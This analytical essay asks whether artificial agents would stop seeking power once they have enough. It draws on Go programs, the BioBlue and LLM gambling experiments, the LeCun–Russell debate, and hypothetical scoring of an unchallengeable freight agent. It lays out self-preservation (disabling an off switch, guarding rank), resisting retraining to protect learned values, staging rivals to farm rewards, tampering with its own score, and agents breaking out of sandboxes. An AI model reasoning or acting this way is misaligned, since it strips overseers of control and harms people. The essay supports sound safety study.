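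The sources are also biased. Caligula's story comes mainly from the class he humiliated, and a good part of Stalin's comes from a successor who wanted to distance himself from Stalin. Augustus and Ashoka wrote their own accounts, so when Augustus says he melted down his statues, or Ashoka says he regrets his war, each is choosing how he wants people to remember him. The contrast between the two groups would probably be smaller if Caligula had left an autobiography and Augustus had fallen out of favour as soon as he died.

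Selection also happens before a ruler takes office, because people with moderate ambitions drop out on the way up. This happens in companies too, but the contest for absolute power is dangerous enough to discourage even more of them. If Stalin wanted more than other people did in 1950, he very likely already did in 1920, so he was probably never an ordinary man whom power changed.

Heirs are useful here because many did nothing to win their position. A king's eldest son who succeeds at fifteen may be ambitious, lazy or shy, so his later demands are better evidence of what power does to people in general. Caligula and Tiberius, who hated flattery, both inherited power, with very different results. Heirs are not a random sample, since they grow up among courtiers and some survive only because their brothers died. But a historician could take every ruler of a long hereditary dynasty, including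 the dull ones, and score their demands year by year from tax records, coins and inscriptions made during their lifetimes. If demands usually rose with time on the throne, even under rulers who faced no war or plot, that would be much stronger evidence for escalation than a biography of a single ruler such as Caligula.

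## Tests of whether artificial agents stop at enough

Researchers can choose an artificial agent's goal, let the agent reach it thousands of times, and record what it does next, whereas historians have to guess what Augustus or Stalin wanted. These tests involve points, potatoes and money rather than rank, but they show several reasons why an agent might carry on after it has enough.

### Winning by a little or by a lot

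In the board game Go, players compete for territory, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning rather than the size of its lead.

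AlphaGo also gave away points when it played against itself. Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed these games, often saw the leading side do this near the end. A lead of 2.5 points with 20 moves left might shrink to half a point. These moves did not always make the win safer, so caution cannot fully explain them. Once every reasonable move wins, a program rewarded only for winning gets no extra reward for choosing the one that gains more territory.

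KataGo, a later Go program, keeps pressing. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how he made it value the score as well, so that it would be more useful for analysing human games and for games in which the weaker player gets a head start. On a full-sized board, which is 19 lines wide, the two programs value a finished game as follows:

AlphaGo: value = 1 for a win, −1 for a loss

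KataGo: value = 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, plus 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((final lead − expected lead) ÷ 19)

The arctangent makes points near the expected lead worth the most and points far from it worth little. If a program is certain to win and expects to finish 20 points ahead, points near a 20-point lead are worth the most to it. The 0.4 sets how much the score matters, and Wu used this figure for all but the first two days of training.

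| Final lead | Value to AlphaGo | Value to KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.21 |

AlphaGo scores a win the same whatever the margin. KataGo scores larger wins higher, and would take about a 5 per cent risk of losing by one point to gain ten more points.

KataGo also resets the expected lead before it works out each move. Once the expected lead is 30, a lead of 30 is worth 1.00 again, and a lead of 40 is worth 1.12. This resembles the king who always wants a little more tribute than he is used to. Ten points above the expected lead are always worth 0.12, so the value of extra points does not rise as KataGo gains them. But a larger lead is always worth more, so KataGo stops only because the game ends.

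AlphaGo still chooses a move with an estimated 99.9 per cent chance of winning over one with a 99 per cent chance. It will take more territory if that makes the win safer, much as Hobbes's ruler seeks more power to protect what he has. Once its estimate can go no higher, extra territory no longer affects its choice.

### Potatoes and runaway eating

A Go program's objective is part of its code. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, can also receive a goal in words, and may not stick to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They told each model that it was an agent living in a simulation and asked it for a number at every step, such as how many potatoes to eat. Each run lasted 100 steps, and each model did ten runs of each of four tasks:

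- keeping one bodily level near a target
- keeping two such levels near their targets
- dividing a harvest between two goods, each worth less the more the model already had
- harvesting potatoes that grew back more slowly if few remained

In the tasks with targets, the levels also rose and fell at random. The models received separate penalties for having too little and too much, but small deviations carried no penalty. A model whose level was too high had to wait for it to fall without eating.

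Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they often did well for tens of steps and then began to eat far too much of one resource. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for 41 steps. It then kept eating the second resource although that level was already too high, and finished 227 units above the target. Another run went much further:

| Step | Eaten, first resource | Eaten, second resource | First level, relative to target | Second level, relative to target |
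|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 45 | 0 | 80 | −2 | +955 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

The model had not become generally confused. When the first level was 6 units too low at step 99, the model ate exactly 6 units at step 100 to correct it, even though the second level was more than 100 times its target.

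Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for these patterns by hand and did not publish failure rates. Their published extracts show that GPT-4o-mini ate one resource without limit in at least three of ten runs. Some other runs went well for all 100 steps.

The models also failed to divide the harvest sensibly. They could collect ten units per step, and the best policy was to keep the totals of the two goods about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku reasonably began to favour the first good when it had less of it. The totals were almost equal by step 7, at 149 and 151, but the model then favoured the first good even more. From step 11 it collected nothing else, and it finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. A hint that balance was beneficial improved performance, but the failures still occurred.

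### Appetite or imitation

The run that ended with 325 units in one helping looks like escalation, because the helpings kept growing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. Models may default to treating more as always better. Their training may have added different goals into one score, so that plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. A long, repetitive task may also push a model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour, a little like boredom or fatigue in people, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose advise caution about that comparison.

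*BioBlue* also suggests that the models continue patterns in their own earlier answers. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and here the text included its previous answers. If it has just eaten 15, 20 and 25 units, then 30 is an obvious continuation, whatever the target. A later version of the paper favours this explanation.

The numbers support self-imitation as the explanation. In the published rows of the long escalation, each amount of the second resource was consistent with adding 5 to the previous one. An agent with a growing appetite would have no particular reason to increase by 5 each time. In a harvesting run, GPT-4o-mini's choices for the first good were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 for the rest of the run. When harvesting potatoes that grew back, it often took too little, repeating 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stood at its maximum, which self-imitation can explain but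 greed cannot.

However, copying does not explain why the models succeeded with one target and failed with two, since a single series of numbers should be just as easy to continue. Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not answer this question. An experimenter could test whether copying caused the escalation by showing the models only the current levels and not their earlier answers, which they did not need for the task. If the models then stopped overeating, the escalation would have come from copying.

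Nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from 2026. Much stronger models have replaced these two, so the experiment is weak evidence about what current models would do. It does show that a model that behaves well for 40 steps may still behave badly at step 50.

### Betting after wins and losses

Gambling is a closer test of what winning does, because each bet is won or lost. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave language models $100 each to play a slot machine until they stopped or ran out of money. The machine paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so on average a player lost 10 cents of every dollar bet. Each bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose the amount in the rest. The first version of the study compared four models, and a later version compared six.

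In the first version, winning seemed to encourage the models. They raised their bets 14.5 per cent of the time after one win and 22 per cent after five in a row. After losses, they did so only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, however long the losing streak. They also kept playing more often after wins. This is what the ratchet model predicts, but five wins in a row had only about a 1 in 400 chance of happening, so the 22 per cent figure comes from relatively few cases.

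The models also had more money after each win. A gambler who always bets a tenth of his money will bet $10 when he has $100 and $12 when he has $120, so his bets rise with every win although his willingness to take risks has not changed. Even after five wins, the models usually did not raise their bets, so they were usually risking a smaller share of their money than before.

In the later version of the study, Lee and colleagues found that models bet a larger share of their money after a loss. Part of that may also be arithmetic, since someone who loses $10 out of $100 and bets another $10 is betting 11 per cent of his money instead of 10. Measuring bets as a share of the balance therefore tends to exaggerate the effect of losing, just as measuring them in dollars tends to exaggerate the effect of winning.

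A separate experiment suggests that continuing to bet after losses caused most of the bankruptcies. LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when it had to bet $70 each time, 5 per cent when it chose a bet once and kept to it, and 85 per cent when it could choose a new amount each round. Its bets were smallest in this last condition, averaging $31, but it always bet again after its first loss, compared with only 18 per cent of the time when the bet was fixed at $70. An agent that never lost would never have to decide whether to bet again after a loss, so we can learn little about it from these bankruptcy rates.

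### Targets that move

Lee and colleagues also gave the models a choice of investments. The risky options all lost 10 per cent on average, and the safe option ended the game. In half of the games, the prompt told the model to set its own target. On a strict count, the four commercial models raised their targets during about a third of these games and almost never in the others. Raises were also more common with the instruction when Lee and colleagues counted only those made after the model had reached its target.

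Of these results, this is the closest to the moving-setpoint model. GPT-4o-mini, for example, doubled its money to $200 and then announced a target of at least $500, to provide "a substantial buffer". Its stated reason resembles Hobbes's but may not be the real cause of its choice.

The instructions may have produced some of this. In later rounds of the slot-machine game, the prompt repeated the request to set a target. A model that had reached its target could stop, but it could also follow the instruction by naming a higher one. The effect of a target also varied between models. It raised GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate in the investment game from 16 to 50 per cent, but made almost no difference to Gemma-2-9B, another small model.

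Lee and colleagues reduced bankruptcies by telling some models that playing the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping at once was the best way to keep their money. When free to choose its bets, Gemini 2.5 Flash then went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games instead of 32. LLaMA's rate fell from 82 to 47 per cent. Gemini's gambling seems to have depended heavily on how it interpreted the task, whereas LLaMA often carried on after being told that stopping was best.

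To test whether the models were imitating the text in front of them, the researchers showed them an example of either a cautious gambler or one who kept raising his bets. Of the three commercial models tested, only Gemini was clearly affected by the example, and only when it could choose its bets. It went bankrupt in 21 per cent of games after the cautious example and in 52 per cent after the bold one. An error in the examples made the bold gambler look slightly more successful than he was, which may account for part of the difference. LLaMA went bankrupt about 82 per cent of the time after either example. Models evidently do not copy every pattern they see, but one example of someone else's behaviour is a weaker prompt than the dozens of their own answers they saw in the potato experiment.

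Lee and colleagues also changed how two models bet by altering their internal activity. They calculated the difference between a model's activity when it bet boldly and when it bet cautiously. Adding this difference while the model was deciding raised its bets. Removing that component of its activity lowered them by about 4 per cent of the balance in Gemma and 5 per cent in LLaMA. A similar method might help to test the ratchet model, if researchers could measure whether each win strengthened the component that causes bold choices. They would have to choose the component carefully, because another pattern of activity predicted how boldly the models would bet but did not change their bets when it was added.

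No one seems to have directly replicated the slot-machine study. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also followed a model, GPT-4.1, through repeated gambles, but studied how the model behaved when playing different characters.

### Agents trained to reach a target

The language models in the potato experiment only read about their targets and rewards. Other researchers train agents directly on Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic rewards, as in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021). Under these rewards, the best plan is to go to the setpoint and stay there.

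Such an agent might still collect more than it currently needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes agents whose vulnerable bodies make it harder for them to look after themselves as their condition worsens. For example, a hungry agent might move more slowly and so find less food. If falling below the target is much more dangerous than rising above it, the agent could do best by keeping a reserve.

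Imperfect learning is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent's target is ten units of food, but during training it never finds more than six. Taking everything is then always the best choice, so the agent may learn to take everything without learning to stop at ten. If its designers switch off learning and put it somewhere with forty units, it may take all forty, even though the reward used in training would have penalised this. The same could happen with rank. An agent that trained against equals, and never got more than six rivals to yield, would have had no practice at stopping when it had enough, and it might first beat every rival only after training had ended.

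Pihlakas and Kuriakose think that training language models on rewards with targets or diminishing returns would make balance the best strategy. They also mention early results from a simulated grid world that may indicate standard reinforcement-learning agents share some of the language models' weaknesses. A sensible reward may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for an agent to stop at enough.

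### A test that involves rank

None of these tests measures a drive for dominance. The tests with potatoes and slot machines have no opponent who could submit. KataGo defeats opponents, but its objective contains only the result and the score, so an opponent's deference adds nothing to it.

A closer test would put a language model in charge of several other agents working on a shared task. The experimenter would randomly assign it a record of zero, three or thirty victories in disputes with them, while keeping its current authority the same. The language model could then give up some of its reward to take control of another agent or make one defer to it. As in the similar test proposed for animals, the ratchet model predicts that the language model will give up more reward after thirty victories than after three.

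The extra authority would have to be useless for the task, or the model might request it only to do the work. The experimenter would also need to hide the model's earlier requests, so that it could not simply continue a rising series. Another group could receive a record of thirty lucky coin tosses, to check whether good fortune in general leads to bolder requests. The model might also imitate the many stories about tyrants in its training data, so the prompts should describe its position in neutral words.

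Reading about thirty victories in a prompt also differs from learning through them, because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To find out whether winning itself can build a lasting drive, researchers would have to train two copies of an agent on the same number of contests, one against opponents it always beats and the other against equals. They could then place both copies at the same rank in a new setting and compare how much each would give up to control other agents.

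## Which brakes an unchallengeable artificial agent would share

An artificial agent might have no drive for dominance to weaken or strengthen. It might still seek power for other reasons, but then much of the evidence about baboons and emperors would not apply to it.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that machines will not want to dominate anyone unless people give them that wish. They think people easily confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate one another. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Natural selection gave animals their goals, whereas people give AI systems theirs. *The Selfish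 Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes how optimists contrast machines with intelligent aliens, who would have evolved and so might share our hunger for power.

Elephants and orangutans give the argument some support. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males occasionally fight over them. The two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain why the males fight, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

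However, a machine can acquire human tastes without evolving. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give machines safe motives, argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025) that this imitation is why they act to some extent as if they cared about approval. They could pick up an interest in dominance the same way.

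### Fetching the coffee

A machine could also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of an online discussion of the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, and there is one chance in a million that someone will switch the robot off on the way. The robot expects 0.999999 points if it ignores this person and 1 point if it can press a button that disables them, so it presses the button. Like Hobbes's ruler, it seeks power to protect what it has, but gaining more power does not reduce its reward.

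LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards. In this example, a penalty of a thousandth of a point for harming anyone would change the robot's choice. Stuart Russell thought that designers could not foresee every harm that needs a penalty. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that a company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

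LeCun also said that people could attack a dangerous machine physically, build another machine to neutralise it, or add new terms to its objective. By definition, attacks and rival machines would not work against an unchallengeable agent, and people could change its objective only if it let them. Zador pointed out that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Stuart Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

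LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means to something else are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise clever animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan that lives alone has little use for subordinates, so we would expect it to lack interest in dominance even if such goals were strong in animals that could benefit from dominating others.

LeCun has not become more worried since. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and blamed the leaky sandboxes that should have contained them. If he is right, the incident supports Stuart Russell's point as well as his own, because the agents broke into another company's systems without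 any wish to dominate it. LeCun made a different argument in Seoul that October. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and progress will be gradual. That is a reason to doubt that an unchallengeable agent will appear suddenly, but not evidence about what such an agent would want.

### Drives as parts of a reward function

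Byrnes treats the human brain as having a reward function, a built-in rule that scores pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and dozens of other things as good or bad. In an artificial agent that learns from rewards, programmers write this rule. The agent could therefore have a dominance drive because they included one, or because other parts of the rule combined to produce it.

Byrnes doubts that even people have an innate drive for dominance or status as such. The wish to lead could be learned, instinctive or both. People learn to avoid playing with loaded guns, for example, but avoid large harmless spiders because of an innate fear. In *Social status part 2/2*, he notes that everyone has a practical reason to lead, since the leader gets to choose the restaurant and the topic of conversation. He thinks instinct also contributes, through a drive to feel admired and another to feel feared,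 each much stronger in some people than in others. Status itself seems to him too abstract to be innate, because a child's brain learns the concept after birth and genes have no obvious way of finding the pattern of activity that will represent it.

If Byrnes is right, secure rank might not satisfy the drive. A king whose subjects obey him from a distance has secure rank, but if he enjoys feeling feared, he needs frightened people in front of him. He might summon them every week even if nobody has resisted him for years.

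Byrnes also proposes that people have an "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when someone we like or admire thinks well of us, or when we imagine that they do. He believes this explains much of people's desire for status, but also why they follow rules when nobody is watching and take pride in doing so. Agents that learn from rewards will lack it unless programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He thinks pressing a reward button whenever a robot obeys a rule would teach it to want people to notice it obeying, which would give it an incentive to deceive them.

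A wish for approval could restrain an unchallengeable agent or make it much worse. Byrnes worries that a machine far more intelligent than people might brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adoration than any human has. Pride seems safer to him because some people care how they would look even to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a character who does not exist. He thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. But Lee had to win elections, so his example is weak evidence about someone with no check on his power.

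### Brakes and accelerators

Suppose an artificial agent has a dominance drive, by design or by accident. Whether it would remove a brake on that drive depends largely on whether the brake is part of what it wants. An agent that wants exactly ten subordinates has no reason to rewrite itself to want twenty, because it now wants only ten. But if an agent wants as many subordinates as possible and its software expires in December, it has a strong reason to delete the expiry date.

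| Influence | In an artificial agent by default | What the agent might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Brakes** | | |
| Fading after a win | Mostly absent | Prevent it, to keep its present goals |
| Bodily cost | Low | Reduce it further |
| Ageing | Absent in software | Remove any expiry date |
| Habituation | Affects learning more than wanting | Keep it if it is part of the goal |
| Competing needs | Absent if it has one goal | Keep needs that it values |
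| End of challenges | Present if only wins count | Create new rivals |
| **Accelerators** | | |
| Deference as victory | Absent unless rewarded | Demand more deference |
| Flattering subordinates | Likely if it can grant favours | Ignore, ban or encourage them |
| Rising expectations | Absent unless designed or learned | Keep them if they are part of the goal |
| Lasting learned values | Present | Protect them |

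A trained program's drive would not fade between contests, because its parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. In the earlier example, the drive lost 20 per cent of its strength between contests. Without that fading, a drive that gains 1 unit per win never levels off, and one that gains 30 per cent per win grows about 498,000-fold over 50 wins instead of 117-fold. The drive also stays at that level when the contests stop, whereas an animal would probably calm down. New training can overwrite old habits, so the drive might weaken a little if the agent went on learning other things, but a designer who wanted reliable fading would have to build it in.

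Dominance would also take a machine less effort. An alpha baboon cannot look for food while he follows a female around, but a program can run another copy of itself to watch the next rival. This uses electricity and hardware that it could use for other things, but that restrains it only if something it wants depends on saving them. Designers could deduct points for every additional thing it controls. Ageing is a weaker brake on a program, which can start again from a backup, than it was on Stalin, whose demands ended when he died at 74. Nobody could force an unchallengeable program to retire, either.

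Habituation is partly automatic. Many learning programs adjust their estimate of what an action is worth by a fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

If a win is worth 1 point, the agent's estimate of that value rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the first three wins, and the tenth win adds less than a thousandth. The agent soon learns almost nothing more from winning, much as the killifish seemed to learn less from each contest. But because it now estimates a win at nearly 1 point, it will keep choosing to fight whenever it has nothing better to do. It would get bored only if a designer made repeated wins worth less, and it might then look for a different kind of opponent.

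Competing needs restrain an animal because it can do only one thing at a time. A program with many copies can pursue all its goals at once, so extra goals restrain it mainly if a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Even that design may fail. In the potato experiment, language models given two targets let one level run far past its target. The end of challenges is also an uncertain brake, since testosterone fell after a takeover in both winning and losing geladas. A machine would stop getting rewards for winning once challenges ended, but its drive to win might not weaken.

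Deference affects only an agent that has learned to value it, and the Go programs had not. But if rivals in training always backed down just before the agent won, it could come to value their backing down as a sign that reward was near. Later retreats that brought no reward would correct this, unless the designers had switched learning off. People who depended on the agent would compete to flatter it, as Roman senators did with their emperors, even if nobody had designed it to enjoy flattery. Other programs could flatter it thousands of times a second. This would have little effect if the agent didn't value praise.

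Learning programs often compare each reward with the predicted reward, but this differs from the king's rising demand for tribute. Bengio mentioned in the debate that some programs use this comparison only as a baseline, which makes learning steadier. The baseline doesn't change which outcomes the program favors. A rising target has to be part of the objective, or the agent has to adopt it, as the gambling models did when the prompt asked them to set their own targets.

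Of the factors that could escalate a drive for dominance, the persistence of learned values is the most likely to arise by itself. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says people usually consider it normal for their values to change as they get older, but he expects a planning machine without Approval Reward to resist such changes. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep that goal, because otherwise it might stop before it succeeded. An agent that had come to love winning would protect that love in the same way, and an agent with a modest target would protect its modesty too. Much therefore depends on what the agent wants when it becomes strong enough to prevent changes.

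### One agent with three rewards

Imagine a program that schedules a country's freight. It has beaten ten rival programs in disputes over trains and lorries, all ten now defer to it, and nobody can overrule it or switch it off. What it does next depends on what its designers rewarded. They might have given it 1 point for each dispute it wins, or 1 point a week for each program that defers to it. Or they might have rewarded it for closing the gap between its rank and a fixed target, which it reaches when all ten defer. Suppose its drive is the square of this gap, as in Keramati and Gutkin's equation, but counts only when its rank is below the target.

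The agent can leave things as they are. It can give one rival its budget back, let that rival resist, and then beat it again within the week. Or it can write a new program that always defers. Suppose that restoring a rival or writing a program lowers the agent's score by 0.2 points. The table shows the agent's score for the week.

| Reward for | Leave things alone | Restore a rival and beat it | Write a program that defers |
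|---|---|---|---|
| Each win | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Each week of deference | 10 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Closing the gap to a fixed rank | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the agent earns points for each win, it creates rivals. It prefers weak ones, because an easy win counts as much as a hard one, and it restores as many as it can. If disputes with people count too, it might provoke a revolt every week in order to put it down. The designers could prevent this by subtracting a point whenever a beaten rival resumes resisting or a new rival appears. The agent would then lose a net 0.2 points for each staged victory.

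The agent with a reward for deference gains nothing from rivals, since a program that resists does not defer. It gains from having more subordinates, which it can write itself. A thousand programs that only defer would earn it 1,000 points a week, and only the supply of computers limits their number. If only deference from people counts, the agent has to influence people, and Byrnes's fear of mass brainwashing becomes relevant. Habituation would not necessarily curb the drive. If a person's first bow is worth 1 point and each later bow is worth half as much as the one before, that person's bows can never add up to more than 2 points, so the agent turns to new people for deference.

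The agent stops if its target is a fixed rank. If it releases a rival, it loses 1 point and regains it by winning again, so it ends up 0.2 points worse off. But a programmer could easily reward the agent for closing the gap to its target and forget to penalise it for letting the gap open. The agent could then release all ten rivals without penalty and reconquer them for a net gain of 98 points. Releasing them one at a time would bring only 0.8 points each, so it would do best to release and reconquer all ten together, again and again.

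None of these designs makes the agent need more dominance over time to get the same reward, because the thousandth win or bow from a new subordinate earns as much as the first. The agent's behaviour can still escalate without limit, since two of the rewards never run out. An agent with access to its own score might skip the contests and set the score to whatever it wanted. It would then have no interest in rank, but it would probably guard the computer that held the score.

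### A satisfied agent that stands guard

The agent that has reached its fixed rank can still do harm to protect it, even though it has no wish for an eleventh subordinate and no reason to stage a revolt. Losing all ten subordinates would lower its score by 100 points, so removing even a one-in-a-million chance of that raises its expected score by 0.0001 points. It will take precautions that lower its score by less than this. It might stop delivering computer parts to a town where somebody could one day build a rival, although it feels no hostility towards the town and would gain nothing else from the shortage.

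LeCun said that a robot's interest in preserving itself disappears once it has brought the coffee. That applies to a job that ends, but the freight agent has to keep its rank every day. Designers could score its rank only until a certain date. If the agent understood its goal correctly, it would not try to extend the date, because nothing afterward would matter to it, though it might guard its rank fiercely until then. Designers could also tell it to ignore any risk below one in a million. If it faced a thousand separate risks just below that limit, it would accept a total risk of only about one in a thousand, which seems acceptable if it means the agent leaves the town alone.

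Satisfying the wish for rank would not remove the agent's other reasons for wanting power. As Byrnes points out, whoever leads can satisfy all their other preferences more easily. If the freight agent also wants to move as many tonnes as possible, it will want more railways, more land and fewer people living on that land, however content it is with its rank. Its pursuit of power would level off only if it could satisfy every one of its goals.

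Some researchers therefore want to give AI systems preferences that are easy to satisfy. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed training them to be averse to risk, so that a small certain gain appeals to them more than a gamble on an enormous one. One formula with this effect is

value of x dollars = 1 − e^(−x/100)

Under this formula, $500 is worth about 0.993, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. Suppose people offer such an agent $500 for honest work, but it could instead try to seize a billion dollars and get nothing if it fails. It will take the $500 unless it is more than 99.3 per cent sure of success. An agent that cared only about the average number of dollars would attempt the seizure even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, because the attempt would yield $1,000 on average.

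But an unchallengeable agent is sure of success. Byrnes argues that offers of this kind work only while people control the agent, and fail once it can take what it wants without risk. Under the formula above, a guaranteed $1 billion is worth 1 and the promised $500 only 0.993, so the agent takes the billion. A defender of the proposal has replied that an agent with such preferences weighs a further $500 the same way however rich it is. That is true of this formula, but an agent that can take both the billion and the $500 doesn't need to choose between them. Byrnes also warns that risk aversion is very different from kindness, because a ruthless agent that feared getting caught would wait for a better plan.

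Preferences that are easy to satisfy don't necessarily make an agent stop, either. A rich man may not bother to earn another dollar because work tires him. Supporters of risk-averse AI see an advantage in machines that don't tire, since even a very rich one would keep working for its employer. But for the same reason, it might keep accumulating power that was almost worthless to it.

A small penalty for each new thing the agent controls would stop most of the accumulation. If it has $1,000, another $100 adds only about 0.00003 to its score, so a penalty of 0.0001 is enough to deter it. The penalty does much less to stop it from guarding what it has. Losing all $1,000 would lower its score by almost a full point, which is close to the largest loss possible, so it will accept the penalty to remove any risk of total loss greater than about 1 in 10,000.

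To remove the agent's motive for guarding against people, designers would have to make it indifferent to whether people depose it, for example by giving it the same score either way. They would need to get this almost exactly right. If the agent got a slightly lower score for losing its rank than for keeping it, and precautions had no downside, it would still guard against everyone. If it got a slightly higher score for losing, it would try to get itself overthrown.
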